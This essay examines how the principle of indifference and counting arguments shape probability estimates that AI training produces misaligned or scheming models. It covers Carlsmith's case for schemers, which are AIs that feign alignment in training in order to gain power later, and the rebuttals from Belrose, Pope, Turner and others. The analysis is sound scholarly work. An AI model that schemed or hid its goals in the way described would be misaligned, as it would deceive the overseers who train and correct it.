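The traditional rule is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal credence to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. According to *Ignorance and Indifference* (Norton, 2008), Keynes named the principle in 1921, but Leibniz had stated the idea in 1678. The principle is about what people ought to believe, while the ignorance prior in the psychology experiments describes the probabilities they tend to start from.

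If the list is "aligned" and "misaligned", the principle of indifference gives misalignment a probability of 1/2. If the list is "aligned", "wants praise", "wants control of its reward" and "wants power", each item gets 1/4 and misalignment gets 3/4. With nineteen unwanted goals and one aligned item, misalignment gets 95%. Splitting "aligned" into three items and leaving "misaligned" whole gives misalignment 1/4.

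Each of these answers is coherent, because the probabilities on each list add up to 100%. But a person following the principle would have to accept all of them. Norton takes an example from Keynes, in which we know only that a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. Equal shares give France a probability of 1/3. If we merge the last two into "the British Isles", France gets 1/2, although we have learned nothing new about the man.

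### The price of ignoring the list

When every possibility gets equal probability, the total for misalignment depends on how many unwanted goals there are and whether they exclude one another. In Halpern and Koller's example, an object that can have any combination of three colors is "colorful" with probability 7/8. If it can have at most one color, the possibilities are red, blue, green and colorless, and the probability is 3/4, the same as for a list of one aligned goal and three unwanted ones. If an AI might instead want any combination of praise, reward and power, seven of the eight combinations include at least one unwanted goal, so the probability of misalignment is 7/8.

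Halpern and Koller asked whether another method of reasoning could avoid this. In the methods they studied, a reasoner starts with a set of statements about probabilities, selects some of the probability distributions that fit those statements, and concludes whatever is true in all the selected distributions. They call a method representation-independent if it gives the same answer after any faithful translation into another vocabulary. A translation is faithful if it leaves unchanged which events include which others, so that the new vocabulary adds no information.

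It has been proved that a method whose probabilities don't depend on how the possibilities are listed can conclude almost nothing beyond what follows by logic if it starts only from facts that are certain. Given only that the AI is either aligned or misaligned, such a method can conclude at most that the probability of misalignment is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the method gave misalignment a probability a, strictly between 0 and 1. One faithful translation replaces "misaligned" with "wants praise", so "wants praise" must also get a, and so must "wants control of its reward" and "wants power". Another translation replaces "misaligned" with "wants praise, control of its reward, or power", which must also get a. But if no two of the three goals can be true together, their probabilities add up to 3a, which is not a. The same problem rules out even a rough estimate such as "at least 10%", because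 the method would then have to give at least 10% to each of eleven mutually exclusive goals, for a total of at least 110%.

The theorem doesn't apply to someone who starts with fixed credences over a fixed set of possibilities and updates them on evidence. And if the starting statements include probabilities, a representation-independent method can sometimes reach conclusions that don't follow from them logically. But Halpern and Koller's example of such a method is contrived. It turns "at least 1/4" into "at least 1/3" and otherwise adds nothing.

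Even these methods have a serious drawback, because they can't assume by default that two unrelated matters are independent. Someone who knows of no connection between an AI's goals and the color of the building that houses it would normally find the probability of "misaligned and in a blue building" by multiplying the two probabilities. A method that always multiplies in such cases can't be representation-independent.

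Halpern and Koller conclude that the choice of language carries information, but they don't think it should fully determine an agent's beliefs. If two agents have different sensors but have observed nothing yet, it seems unreasonable for them to disagree about the distance to a tree. They suggest requiring the same answer only under reasonable translations, such as from "colorful" to a list of colors, and not under odd ones, such as from "red" to "sparrow".

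The argument about a and 3a needs two kinds of translation, one that splits misalignment into parts and one that replaces the whole with one part. A person could accept the first and reject the second, since "wants praise" is narrower than "misaligned". Splitting would then not change the total probability she gives misalignment, but she would have to base that total on something other than ignorance.

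### Cubes and chords

The same problem arises for quantities that vary continuously, where nobody has written a list. *Indifference* (van Fraassen, 1989) describes a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm and asks how likely it is that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm. Someone who knows nothing else could treat equal ranges of edge length, face area or volume as equally likely.

| Quantity | All cubes | Cubes with edges up to 1 cm | Probability |
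|---|---|---|---|
| Edge length | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

Each row describes the same cubes. The choice of scale does the work that the choice of items does on a list.

Suppose all we know about an AI's goals is that they reach somewhere between one day and 100 years into the future. If every year in that range is equally likely, there is a 99% chance that the goals reach more than a year ahead. If each tenfold increase is equally likely, so that one to ten days is as likely as ten to 100 days, the chance is 44%. A person can get either number without knowing anything about how training affects an AI's goals.

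Bertrand's chord problem, from 1888, is the best-known puzzle of this kind. The problem is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the center is uniformly distributed, 1/3 if its endpoints are, and 1/4 if its midpoint is.

### An appeal to symmetry

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the chord problem had a single answer. He thought that details the problem leaves out should not affect the solution. The problem doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer should stay the same if the circle is larger or further to the left. Jaynes found only one distribution of chords that met these conditions, and it gives 1/2.

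This approach also helps with the cubes. If the unit of measurement doesn't matter, a doubling from 1 to 2 should count the same as a doubling from 2 to 4. For a cube with an edge between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that the edge is under 2 cm is then log 2/log 3, or 0.631. The probability that the area of a face is under 4 cm² is log 4/log 9, which is also 0.631. The two answers agree as long as the range doesn't include zero.

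The same difficulty arises in a puzzle about wine and water. A glass holds 10 cc of the two liquids, with at least 1 cc of each, and we want the probability that at least half of it is water. Van Fraassen shows that the same logarithmic rule gives 0.267 when applied to water's share of the glass and 0.5 when applied to the ratio of wine to water. Norton quotes Jaynes as conceding that this problem leaves so much open that no solution could respect all of its symmetries.

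Even Jaynes's answer to the chord problem is in doubt. Drory's *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015) argues that all three of Bertrand's answers follow from the symmetries Jaynes used. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) requires only that rotating the circle make no difference, and proves that any probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent with indifference.

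For a list of AI goals, the relevant symmetry would be swapping labels. If swapping two goals leaves a person's state of knowledge unchanged, she should give them the same credence, and if this holds for every pair in a list of n goals, each gets 1/n. But swapping goals never turns a list of two into a list of four, so the argument supports equal shares on both lists and gives no reason to prefer one list over the other. It also requires ignorance that few people have. For anyone who knows that the designers were trying to build an aligned system, "aligned" and "wants paperclips" are not interchangeable.

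### Starting from what explains the outcome

A different reply is to apply indifference to the process that produces the outcome. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) claims that the chord problem has a unique solution if we apply indifference at the point where the randomness enters. In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, Huemer (2009) proposes more generally that we give equal probabilities to the possibilities at the most basic level of explanation.

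In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles, then turns a lamp on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Equal probabilities for "on" and "off" give the lamp a 1/2 chance of being on, but equal probabilities for the three colors give 1/3. Huemer prefers 1/3 because the marble's color explains the state of the lamp. In the order of explanation, causes come before their effects, parts before wholes, and specific properties before the general ones that an object has because of them.

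The lamp example is convincing, but others depend on facts that the problem leaves out. Huemer's driver travels 100 miles in between one and two hours, and we want the probability that the trip took at most an hour and a half. Spreading probability evenly over the possible durations gives 1/2, and spreading it evenly over the possible speeds gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because the speed determines how long the trip takes. But if the driver had decided when to arrive and chosen her speed to match, the planned duration would explain the speed, and the answer would be 1/2. We therefore need to know how she chose her speed before we can apply the rule.

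For AI goals, the rule favors the longer of our two lists. An AI is misaligned because it wants praise, power, or something else its designers would not want, so the specific goal is more basic than the misalignment. But each of those goals can be divided into more specific ones, such as wanting praise from one kind of user, and so can the goals that designers would welcome. The rule therefore favors ever finer lists, but it doesn't determine the proportion of wanted to unwanted goals on them.

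It also leads her to apply indifference at a more basic level than goals. Huemer imagines an artificial brain with 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. He treats the states as equally likely, which gives pain a probability of 2.5% instead of the 1/3 that comes from treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely. For a trained AI, she would treat every setting of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as equally likely and find out what share of the settings produces each goal. Nobody knows those shares. Training also determines the final parameters, so the basic level may be the things that vary between training runs, such as the random numbers a run starts from.

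Huemer admits that we don't always know the most basic level, and that sometimes neither of two descriptions is more basic. In the first case, he suggests using the most basic level we know of and revising our credences if we discover a deeper one. This is reasonable, but two people who know of different levels can both follow the rule correctly and give misalignment different total probabilities.

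### Symmetrical evidence

Gallow (2022), in *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances*, distinguishes two principles. Under the strong one, a person without evidence should treat equally all the possibilities she recognizes. The weak one requires only that she give two claims equal credence if her evidence supports them equally. It doesn't imply that having no evidence makes any two claims symmetrical. Keynes and the philosopher Roger White defend versions of the weak principle.

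White argues that the paradoxes come from a mistake about the evidence, not from the principle. Applied to our two lists, his reasoning starts with someone who judges from the short list that she has as much reason to believe "aligned" as "misaligned". From the long list, she judges that she has as much reason to believe "aligned" as "wants praise". She then seems to have as much reason to believe "wants praise" as "misaligned". But an AI that wanted power would also be misaligned, so she has more reason to believe "misaligned". The contradiction appears before she assigns any probabilities, so at least one of her judgments about the evidence was wrong.

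This is a good defense of the weak principle, but now she can't get an answer from it until she finds out which judgment was wrong. To apply it to a list of AI goals, she needs a positive reason to think her evidence supports the items equally, and failing to think of a difference between them isn't enough.

Critics can also question the step from two judgments to a third. We may have no more reason to believe one claim than another simply because the evidence doesn't let us compare them. If we can't compare "aligned" with "misaligned" or with "wants praise", we can't infer from this how the last two compare. Meacham also concludes, in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, that White's defense of indifference fails.

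### The most cautious answer

Gallow cites Pettigrew (2016) as arguing for exactly the strong principle. Pettigrew's argument appeals to accuracy and risk. Arguments of this type penalize a person's credences for being far from the truth, and recommend the credences whose worst possible penalty is smallest. A common penalty is the sum of the squared errors, where the error for each item is the gap between the person's credence and 1 if the item is true, or 0 if it is false.

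On the list with one aligned item and three unwanted goals, giving each item a probability of 1/4 produces a penalty of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75, whichever item is true. Any other division risks a larger penalty. For example, giving "aligned" 1/2 and each unwanted goal 1/6 produces a penalty of 1.00 if one of those goals is true. Equal shares therefore minimize the largest possible penalty, and they give misalignment a total probability of 3/4.

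But we could also compute the penalty for the simpler question of whether the AI is misaligned at all.

| Her credences | Total for misalignment | Worst penalty, four items | Worst penalty, two items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 for each of the four items | 3/4 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 for "aligned", 1/6 for each unwanted goal | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Her cautious total probability of misalignment is 3/4 if errors are counted on the long list and 1/2 if they are counted on the short one. The argument gives her a reason to assign equal probabilities once she has a list, so it strengthens the principle of indifference, but her total still depends on which list she uses. A defender of this approach has to say when mistaking one AI goal for another should be penalized. Someone deciding whether to release a system may care only whether it is safe, while someone trying to correct its training may also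 need to know which unwanted goal it has.

### Ignorance without probabilities

Norton keeps the principle of indifference but rejects the assumption that probabilities can represent complete ignorance. Huemer's rule requires a reason to prefer one description over another, and Norton points out that some pairs of descriptions are too alike for there to be one. Suppose we know only that the ratio of water to wine in a glass is between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water is then also between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over the first ratio gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water than wine, but spreading it evenly over the second gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine than water. Swapping water and wine turns one description into the other, so any reason to prefer one is an equally good reason to prefer the other.

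Norton then asks what complete ignorance would look like if beliefs didn't have to be probabilities. If a list contains "aligned", "wants praise" and "has some other unwanted goal", someone who is ignorant about all three holds the same degree of belief in each, which he writes as I. If she merges the last two into "misaligned", she is still ignorant, so she holds equal degrees of belief in the two remaining items. Her belief in "aligned" is still I, so her belief in "misaligned" must also be I, the same as her belief in each of the two items she merged.

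No probability other than zero can behave this way, because the value I would have to equal I plus I. Zero doesn't work either, because the probabilities of all the items have to add up to 100%. Norton concludes that every claim that could be either true or false gets the single value I, which isn't a number.

His solution works with any list of AI goals, and splitting an item never changes the degrees of belief, but it is not very informative. A person in this state holds the same degree of belief, I, in "the AI wants paperclips" as in "the AI wants anything but paperclips". She can't use I to calculate the expected loss from releasing the system or to choose between two bets. This may be the right description of someone who knows nothing, but people who have heard of specification gaming or know how designers train AIs do know something.

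One compromise, which philosophers call imprecise credence, is to represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, argues that such sets can handle ignorance largely as Norton wants while staying close to ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, notes that some authors have used them to try to defend the principle of indifference against its paradoxes.

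### Bounds that ignore the number of items

The statistician Peter Walley developed a model of this type, the imprecise Dirichlet model, in the 1990s. Suppose someone could examine finished AI systems and find out what each one wants. A standard way to combine her observations with a prior opinion is to act as if she had already seen s imaginary systems, a share t of which were misaligned. If she then examines N real systems and finds that n are misaligned, her credence that the next one will be misaligned is

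(n + st) / (N + s).

The principle of indifference would take t from the list, as 1/2 for two items or 3/4 for four. Walley lets t take every value between 0 and 1. The lowest and highest credences are then

n / (N + s) and (n + s) / (N + s).

Neither bound depends on the number of items on her list. If she examines ten systems, finds no misaligned ones, and sets s = 2, the lower bound on the probability of misalignment is 0/12, or 0, and the upper bound is 2/12, or about 17%, whether her list names one unwanted goal or fifty.

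The result is quite different if she adds one imaginary system for every item on the list, as in the earlier version of the sampling model. With one aligned and one misaligned item, the probability of misalignment after ten aligned systems is 1/12, or 8%. If she splits the misaligned item into nine, she adds nine imaginary misaligned systems, and the probability after the same evidence is 9/20, or 45%. Walley's bounds don't change with the number of items because s is fixed in advance.

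She must calculate the upper bound for misalignment as a whole directly from the number of misaligned systems, not by adding up the bounds for the nine unwanted goals. Each of those bounds is 17%, so they add up to about 150%. But the two imaginary systems can't each count toward all nine goals at once, so the overall upper bound is still 17%.

With no data, N and n are both 0, so the bounds are 0/2 and 2/2, or 0 and 1. The model then places no limit on the probability of misalignment, in keeping with Halpern and Koller's theorem about reasoning only from facts that are certain. Evidence narrows the bounds. The gap between them is s/(N + s), which falls to 17 percentage points after ten systems and about 2 points after a hundred.

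She still has to choose s, for which Walley recommended 1 or 2. After ten aligned systems, the upper bound is 9% with s = 1 and 17% with s = 2. The choice of s affects how quickly she learns, but unlike the choice of t, it doesn't favor one hypothesis over another before she has data.

For AI goals, the hardest requirement to meet is suitable data. The systems she examines must resemble the one she wants to predict, but a future system may be far more capable than any she has seen. She must also be able to identify their goals, but a schemer would try to appear aligned. If two of her ten apparently aligned systems were schemers, the correct bounds would be 2/12 and 4/12, or 17% and 33%, instead of 0 and 17%.

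## Counting arguments for misaligned goals

Nobody has a set of finished AI systems whose goals are known for certain, so much of the case for expecting schemers comes from asking which goals would be compatible with good performance in training. A counting argument concludes that an AI probably has a certain kind of goal because there are more goals of that kind. The list of goals could affect both the count and the step from the count to a probability.

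### Carlsmith's strict and hazy versions

Carlsmith sets out the argument in four steps:

1. To get high reward in training, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can get high reward with a very wide range of goals, as long as scheming is a good way to gain power.
3. In this sense, there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

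In the coin example, an AI that isn't scheming has to want gold coins, something that appeared alongside them in training, or the reward itself. A schemer can want paperclips, staples or happiness, because it will collect the coins anyway to protect its chance of getting power later.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. If we give every goal the same probability, three non-schemer goals and 97 schemer goals make the probability of a schemer 97%. He doesn't rest his case on it, since training might favor one kind of model however many there are of the other. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version:

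1. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still get high reward, again assuming that scheming is a good strategy.
2. So unless we have some further account of why training won't produce a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight.

He admits that this is not especially principled, but something like it accounts for a large part of his credence in schemers.

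Carlsmith's final figure of 25% is well below what a literal count would suggest, because he also weighs considerations that make scheming less likely. Scheming may not be a good way to gain power, since training could keep changing a schemer's goals even while it performed well. Some other explanations of why an AI would scheme apply only to AIs with particular goals, such as wanting AIs in general to gain power, which narrows the range of schemer goals. Schemers also have to reason about how good performance now will serve their later aims, which may reduce their reward. Carlsmith warns that people who compare the number of schemer and non-schemer goals can overlook how strongly training favors some goals over others.

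### The parallel with overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions. They point out that trained networks usually handle new examples well, even though a parallel counting argument predicts that they will overfit, meaning that they fit their training examples but fail on new ones. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on examples it hasn't seen. By the parallel argument, there are "more" networks that overfit, so we should expect training to produce one.

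One of their examples is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network trained on only 992 of the problems. A function that gets all 992 right can give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other problems, so the number of such functions has about 430 million digits. One picked at random would get about one new problem in 19,999 right, but the trained network generalized to new problems.

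Networks can represent bad functions, so we can't exclude these from the count as impossible. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks got nearly perfect scores on the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Their parameters were usually close to those of good networks, yet ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

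This refutes the strict argument, because it shows that a huge majority on one side of the count doesn't make that side likely. It is much weaker evidence against schemers. A schemer would also do well on new examples, at least until it had a real opportunity to gain power, so we'd expect roughly the same good test results with or without scheming.

Belrose and Pope nevertheless put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. Moving from Carlsmith's 25% (odds of 1 to 3) to 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) would take evidence that favors "not a schemer" by a factor of 333. Someone who gives up an argument for a hypothesis only returns to the probability she gave the hypothesis before hearing the argument, and it isn't clear why that should be 0.1% for scheming.

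They offer some direct evidence, though briefly. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, but a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. Networks also behave like collections of shallower networks, which might be bad at the chains of if-then reasoning that scheming requires. Both points are evidence against schemers, but they seem far too weak to justify a factor of 333. A model that writes out its reasoning, for instance, doesn't have to fit the whole chain into a single pass through the network.

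### Whether a network has goals to count

Belrose and Pope blame the failure of both arguments on the principle of indifference, and cite its paradoxes. Someone could keep the argument about schemers but reject the one about overfitting by using Huemer's restricted principle, which allows equal probabilities only at the most basic level of explanation. If an AI's goal explains its behavior, we may assign equal probabilities to goals but not to behaviors. The overfitting argument counts functions, which describe behavior, so it would fail while the argument about schemers survived.

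Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's principle, but argue that it wouldn't help anyway. They use "goal realism" for the view that an underlying goal explains what an AI does, as if the network had a slot for the goal and separate machinery for achieving whatever is in the slot. They prefer "goal reductionism", on which an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people talk about goals to summarize the resulting behavior. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks fully separating the goal from the machinery would be inefficient, because the network would have to keep information that is useful only for goals it doesn't have.

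They also argue that an explicit goal inside a system might matter less than it seems. In their example, a hospital's planning system asks a language model for many plans, scores each one by its risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough plans to choose from, the system might tell the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. It probably wouldn't pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because the scoring program learned from ordinary medical plans, and nothing in them would lead it to give blackmail an especially low score.

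In his reply to the essay, Carlsmith said this left out something obvious about people. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he has that goal in mind when he plans the trip. If AIs plan the same way, their goals explain their behavior in a fairly ordinary sense. He agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if AIs have goals only in a loose sense. Replying to a different critic, Belrose called the attack on goal realism "an argument in the alternative", meant for people who still accept some form of indifference.

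The hospital example seems to me a fair warning about simple systems, but Carlsmith's 25% applies only to models that are goal-directed and understand their situation. Doubts about whether AIs have goals should therefore lower the probability that models meet this condition, but needn't change the 25%. If someone thinks the condition is 40% likely to hold, this route to scheming adds 10 percentage points to their total. Goal realism also wouldn't be enough to justify counting goals under Huemer's principle, because a network's parameters are more basic than its goals.

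### Counting networks instead of goals

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, replied that the overfitting argument should be based on counting programs instead of functions. Suppose we want a program that fits some points on a straight line. The line is only one function, while a great many functions memorize the points and do something arbitrary everywhere else. But many different programs compute the same line, since we could take the shortest one and add any number of comments without changing what it computes. The programs that compute the line can therefore outnumber the programs that memorize the points.

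Many settings of a network's parameters can produce the same behavior. Hubinger thinks a valid counting argument has to count networks or programs, and that such a count predicts that networks will generalize. If he is right, the overfitting example shows that people shouldn't count functions, but it doesn't show what counting networks or programs would imply about schemers.

Alex Turner, who has dismissed two of his own earlier papers as irrelevant counting arguments, published a separate criticism in March 2024. He agrees with Hubinger that counting functions is a mistake, but he thinks repairing the argument requires estimating what share of parameter settings leads to scheming, which is far harder. Until someone makes that estimate, he regards the well-known counting arguments as practically no evidence that scheming will appear in models trained on large amounts of text and then lightly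 trained on human feedback.

Turner explicitly leaves out systems trained to pursue goals autonomously. Carlsmith is writing about models trained on long, varied real-world tasks, so Turner's criticism applies to only part of Carlsmith's argument.

Hubinger says his arguments were always about networks, but Turner doubts it. In a talk, Hubinger had compared three kinds of AI to three religious figures. Jesus Christ wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther follows the Bible, and Blaise Pascal behaves well to avoid punishment. Hubinger counted one Christ, several Luthers and a huge number of Pascals, since a Pascal can care about anything. Turner objected that infinitely many parameter settings produce the same behavior, so a count of networks could never give just one Christ. Hubinger answered that he had simplified for a talk. He also accepted that nobody understands parameter space well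 enough to count over it effectively.

The talk shows how the way someone lists possibilities can affect the count. Hubinger counts several Luthers partly because a Luther might follow any of several identical copies of the Bible. But a network could also store a Christ's values in several places, which would give several Christs. Hubinger's ranking may still be right, but these counts don't establish it, because he split the Luthers by a difference he ignored for the Christs.

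### Bob's dinner

In reply to the overfitting parallel, Carlsmith argues that giving overfitting substantial weight would have been reasonable before anyone knew how networks behave. He asks us to imagine that Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a strict count gives a 91% probability (1,000/1,101) that he ate Chinese food, but Carlsmith says only that the probability should be "hefty".

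We then learn that Bob also went out the week before. He could have chosen from a thousand movie theaters, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Counting the options would have wrongly led us to expect a movie, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our minds much about the restaurant.

The comparison gives counting slightly too much weight. Networks have generalized on a very large number of tasks, so in a better comparison, Bob would avoid the most common option week after week. We should then trust the count much less when we guess where he ate. But we still wouldn't know what he likes, and it might be Chinese food, so this doesn't justify making the probability tiny.

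Someone who argues that networks are unlikely to scheme because they don't overfit has to name a property that training favors, and show that functions that generalize have it and schemers don't. Carlsmith considers two candidates. One is simplicity, which schemers might also have, since a schemer can get by with a very simple goal. The other is behaving similarly on old and new examples, but a schemer pursues the same goal on both. He says he would be happy to focus less on counting if we had good evidence about what training favors.

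### Where the list changes the count

The restaurants in Bob's city are separate buildings. If we divide the Chinese ones into Sichuan and Cantonese, there are still a thousand of them. Even here, we have to choose to count restaurants rather than cuisines, since counting cuisines would give each cuisine a probability of 1/3. Goals are harder to count because they don't come in separate units.

Suppose a list has two non-schemer goals (gold coins and the reward itself) and two schemer goals (paperclips and staples). We could split paperclips into nine goals by size and color, and do the same for staples. We could also split the non-schemer goals. An AI that wants gold coins might have any of nine preferences about which coin to pick up first when several are equally easy to reach. Such a preference only breaks ties, so it doesn't reduce the AI's reward. An AI that wants reward could have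 the same kind of preference among equally good ways to get it. The table gives each item on a list the same probability.

| List | Non-schemer goals | Schemer goals | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splits | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Schemer goals split into nine each | 2 | 18 | 90% |
| All goals split into nine each | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| Non-schemer goals split into nine each | 18 | 2 | 10% |

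A defender of the argument can fairly object that tie-breaking preferences are trivial, and that a schemer could have them too. If so, schemer and non-schemer goals split equally and their shares don't change. But then the answer depends on the initial list of goals. Someone who started with two non-schemer goals and 98 schemer goals would still give schemers a 98% probability, and she would need a reason for starting with that list.

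We can't avoid the choice by listing every possible goal. A schemer might want exactly n paperclips, for any whole number n, and a coin collector might break ties in favor of the coin closest to n centimeters from the wall. Both sides then have infinitely many goals, and we can pair them one to one, so neither side has more in that sense. A real network's limited memory lets it represent only finitely many goals, but if we rely on that limit, we are counting networks again.

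If one set of goals contains all of another set plus some extra goals, we can say it has more goals however we list them. For example, there are more goals that involve paperclips than goals that involve red paperclips, because every goal that involves red paperclips also involves paperclips. We can't compare schemers and non-schemers this way, because the two groups don't overlap.

Carlsmith's first two steps contain a claim that doesn't depend on how many goals we list. A schemer's ability to get high reward mostly doesn't depend on its goal, once the goal is ambitious enough to make scheming worthwhile, whereas a non-schemer's does. If this is true, training will do little to correct the goals of a model that is already scheming, which is worrying however many such goals there are. But we can't infer from this how likely training is to produce a schemer in the first place. To get from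 "many kinds of goal would suffice for scheming" to "most goals would suffice", we need a measure, a fixed rule that assigns a size to every set of goals. Carlsmith seems aware of this, since he writes of the "number (and/or 'measure')" of schemer-like goals. With a fixed measure, splitting a set of goals into smaller sets doesn't change its total size, but the conclusion is only as good as the reasons for choosing that measure.

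The hazy argument has no formula, so the table doesn't apply to it directly. But it starts from an impression that there are many ways to be a schemer. The experiments on naming and splitting suggest that listing the ways one by one strengthens such impressions, although nobody has tested this for schemers.

Splitting a goal into several can also make scheming look less likely while making misalignment look more likely. Suppose a list has one aligned goal (gold coins), one misgeneralized goal (gold things of any kind) and two schemer goals. If each goal is equally likely, the probability of scheming is 50% and the probability of misalignment is 75%. If the misgeneralized goal is split into seven and all ten goals are again treated as equally likely, scheming falls to 20% and misalignment rises to 90%. Whether a longer list makes AI look more dangerous therefore depends on which goals its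 author split.

### Disputes in 2025 and 2026

The online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, include the question of why an AI would aim at anything other than what people trained it to aim at. The answer is headed "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." A reviewer of Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* took this to be the kind of argument they criticize. The heading alone explains only why an unwanted goal is possible. It becomes a counting argument if we add, as the reviewer did, that almost all of the ways to perform well in training lead to different behavior outside it.

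The reviewer's counterexample was a video-game experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2023. They trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right edge of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead. When they moved the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. A vast number of strange goals would also have fitted those episodes, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

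Another commenter held that unwanted results far outweigh wanted ones, even if we weight each result by any reasonable guess about what training favors. The reviewer asked why this wouldn't also rule out things networks already do well, such as recognizing images. AI assistants can also follow instructions in other languages, even though their instruction training was in English. The commenter gave no specific weighting that would answer the reviewer's question.

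The video-game agent was far too simple to scheme, so moving the coin exposed its mistake and training could correct it. As another reply to the reviewer pointed out, an AI capable of scheming could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, and moving the coin would not reveal that goal. So the two sides could agree about the game and still disagree about advanced AI.

The same reply defended counting by comparing a long list of goals, beginning "The goal is AARDVARK" and "The goal is ABACUS", with a list containing only "The goal is HELPFULNESS". This count clearly depends on the words available. The dictionary has one entry for helpfulness, but an AI could be helpful to its user, to its developer or to everyone, and could weigh their interests in many ways. The reply also had a better argument, which doesn't need the dictionary. A program that leaves its goal blank and fills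 the blank with whatever happens to be in memory is short, and its goal is almost certainly not helpfulness. That argument works only if training produces something like a program with a blank for its goal, which Belrose and Pope deny.

The reviewer used a coin to show why the number of alternatives can be irrelevant. Suppose a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is close to 60%, because the flips make values near 60% far more probable than the rest.

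*counting arguments and ai* compares counting arguments that AI can't do something to a creationist argument about proteins. Creationists count the possible sequences of amino acids, note that hardly any work, and conclude that a working protein could not have arisen at random. Counting unwanted goals can mislead in the same way, because evolution and training don't pick from all the possibilities at random.

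A related post from May 2026 compares describing an AI by its goals to using a Mercator projection, on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. The author thinks that describing an AI this way can distort proportions too. One commenter replied that the choice of map hardly matters, because friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of possibilities. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. That is a fair objection to "almost any", because the phrase requires some way of counting the spaces. The commenter's point would be stronger if friendly goals took up a small share of every one of the few spaces that people have good reason to use, but nobody in the discussion showed this.

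The author also gave an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Someone who counted sequences would expect intelligent animals to have no legs, but evolution produces legs readily. We don't know whether training can produce friendly goals as readily, so the example doesn't show that AI will be safe.

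The author still thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how people actually train AI. The commenter came close to agreeing. Using numbers invented for illustration, the commenter gave a random but very capable network practically no chance of being friendly, a network that had learned from human text about a 20% chance, and the same network after further training perhaps a 50% chance. On those numbers, nearly all of the final probability comes from training rather than the original count.

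## Priors that give the same total under every split

A fixed measure gives misalignment the same total probability however we split the goals. We build one by choosing a set of underlying possibilities, called a base space, and a rule that assigns a weight to each of its regions. The probability of misalignment is then the weight of the region in which the AI is misaligned.

Suppose a toy network has three parameters, each either 0 or 1. It has eight possible settings, and we give each a probability of 1/8. The table sorts the same eight settings by a short list of goals and by a long one.

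| Parameter settings | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 001, 010, 011, 100 | Aligned | Wants gold coins |
| 101 | Misaligned | Wants gold things of any kind |
| 110 | Misaligned | Wants the reward itself |
| 111 | Misaligned | Wants paperclips |

Misalignment covers three of the eight settings, so its probability is 37.5% on both lists. Giving every item on a list the same probability would have made it 50% on the short list and 75% on the long one.

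We still have to choose the weights. If each parameter is 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same three settings have a total probability of about 77%, again on both lists. Each total depends on a rule for weighting the settings and not on ignorance alone, as we would expect from Halpern and Koller's theorem. Two people can therefore agree that splitting shouldn't matter and still disagree about misalignment because they use different measures. Researchers have studied measures over network parameters, descriptions and utility functions, and we can try each of them on AI goals.

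### Volume in parameter space

A network's parameters determine its function, meaning the output it gives for each input. Different parameters can give the same function, for example when two neurons swap places along with their connections. If we draw the parameters at random, the probability of getting a particular function is the share of the parameter space that produces it. Researchers call this share the function's volume.

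*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) is an early statement of the idea that simple functions take up more volume in parameter space. It argued that networks meet the conditions for such a bias, one of which is that the procedure for turning parameters into a function is itself simple. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) offered a more intuitive reason, which is that complex functions usually place more constraints on the parameters, and each constraint reduces the volume.

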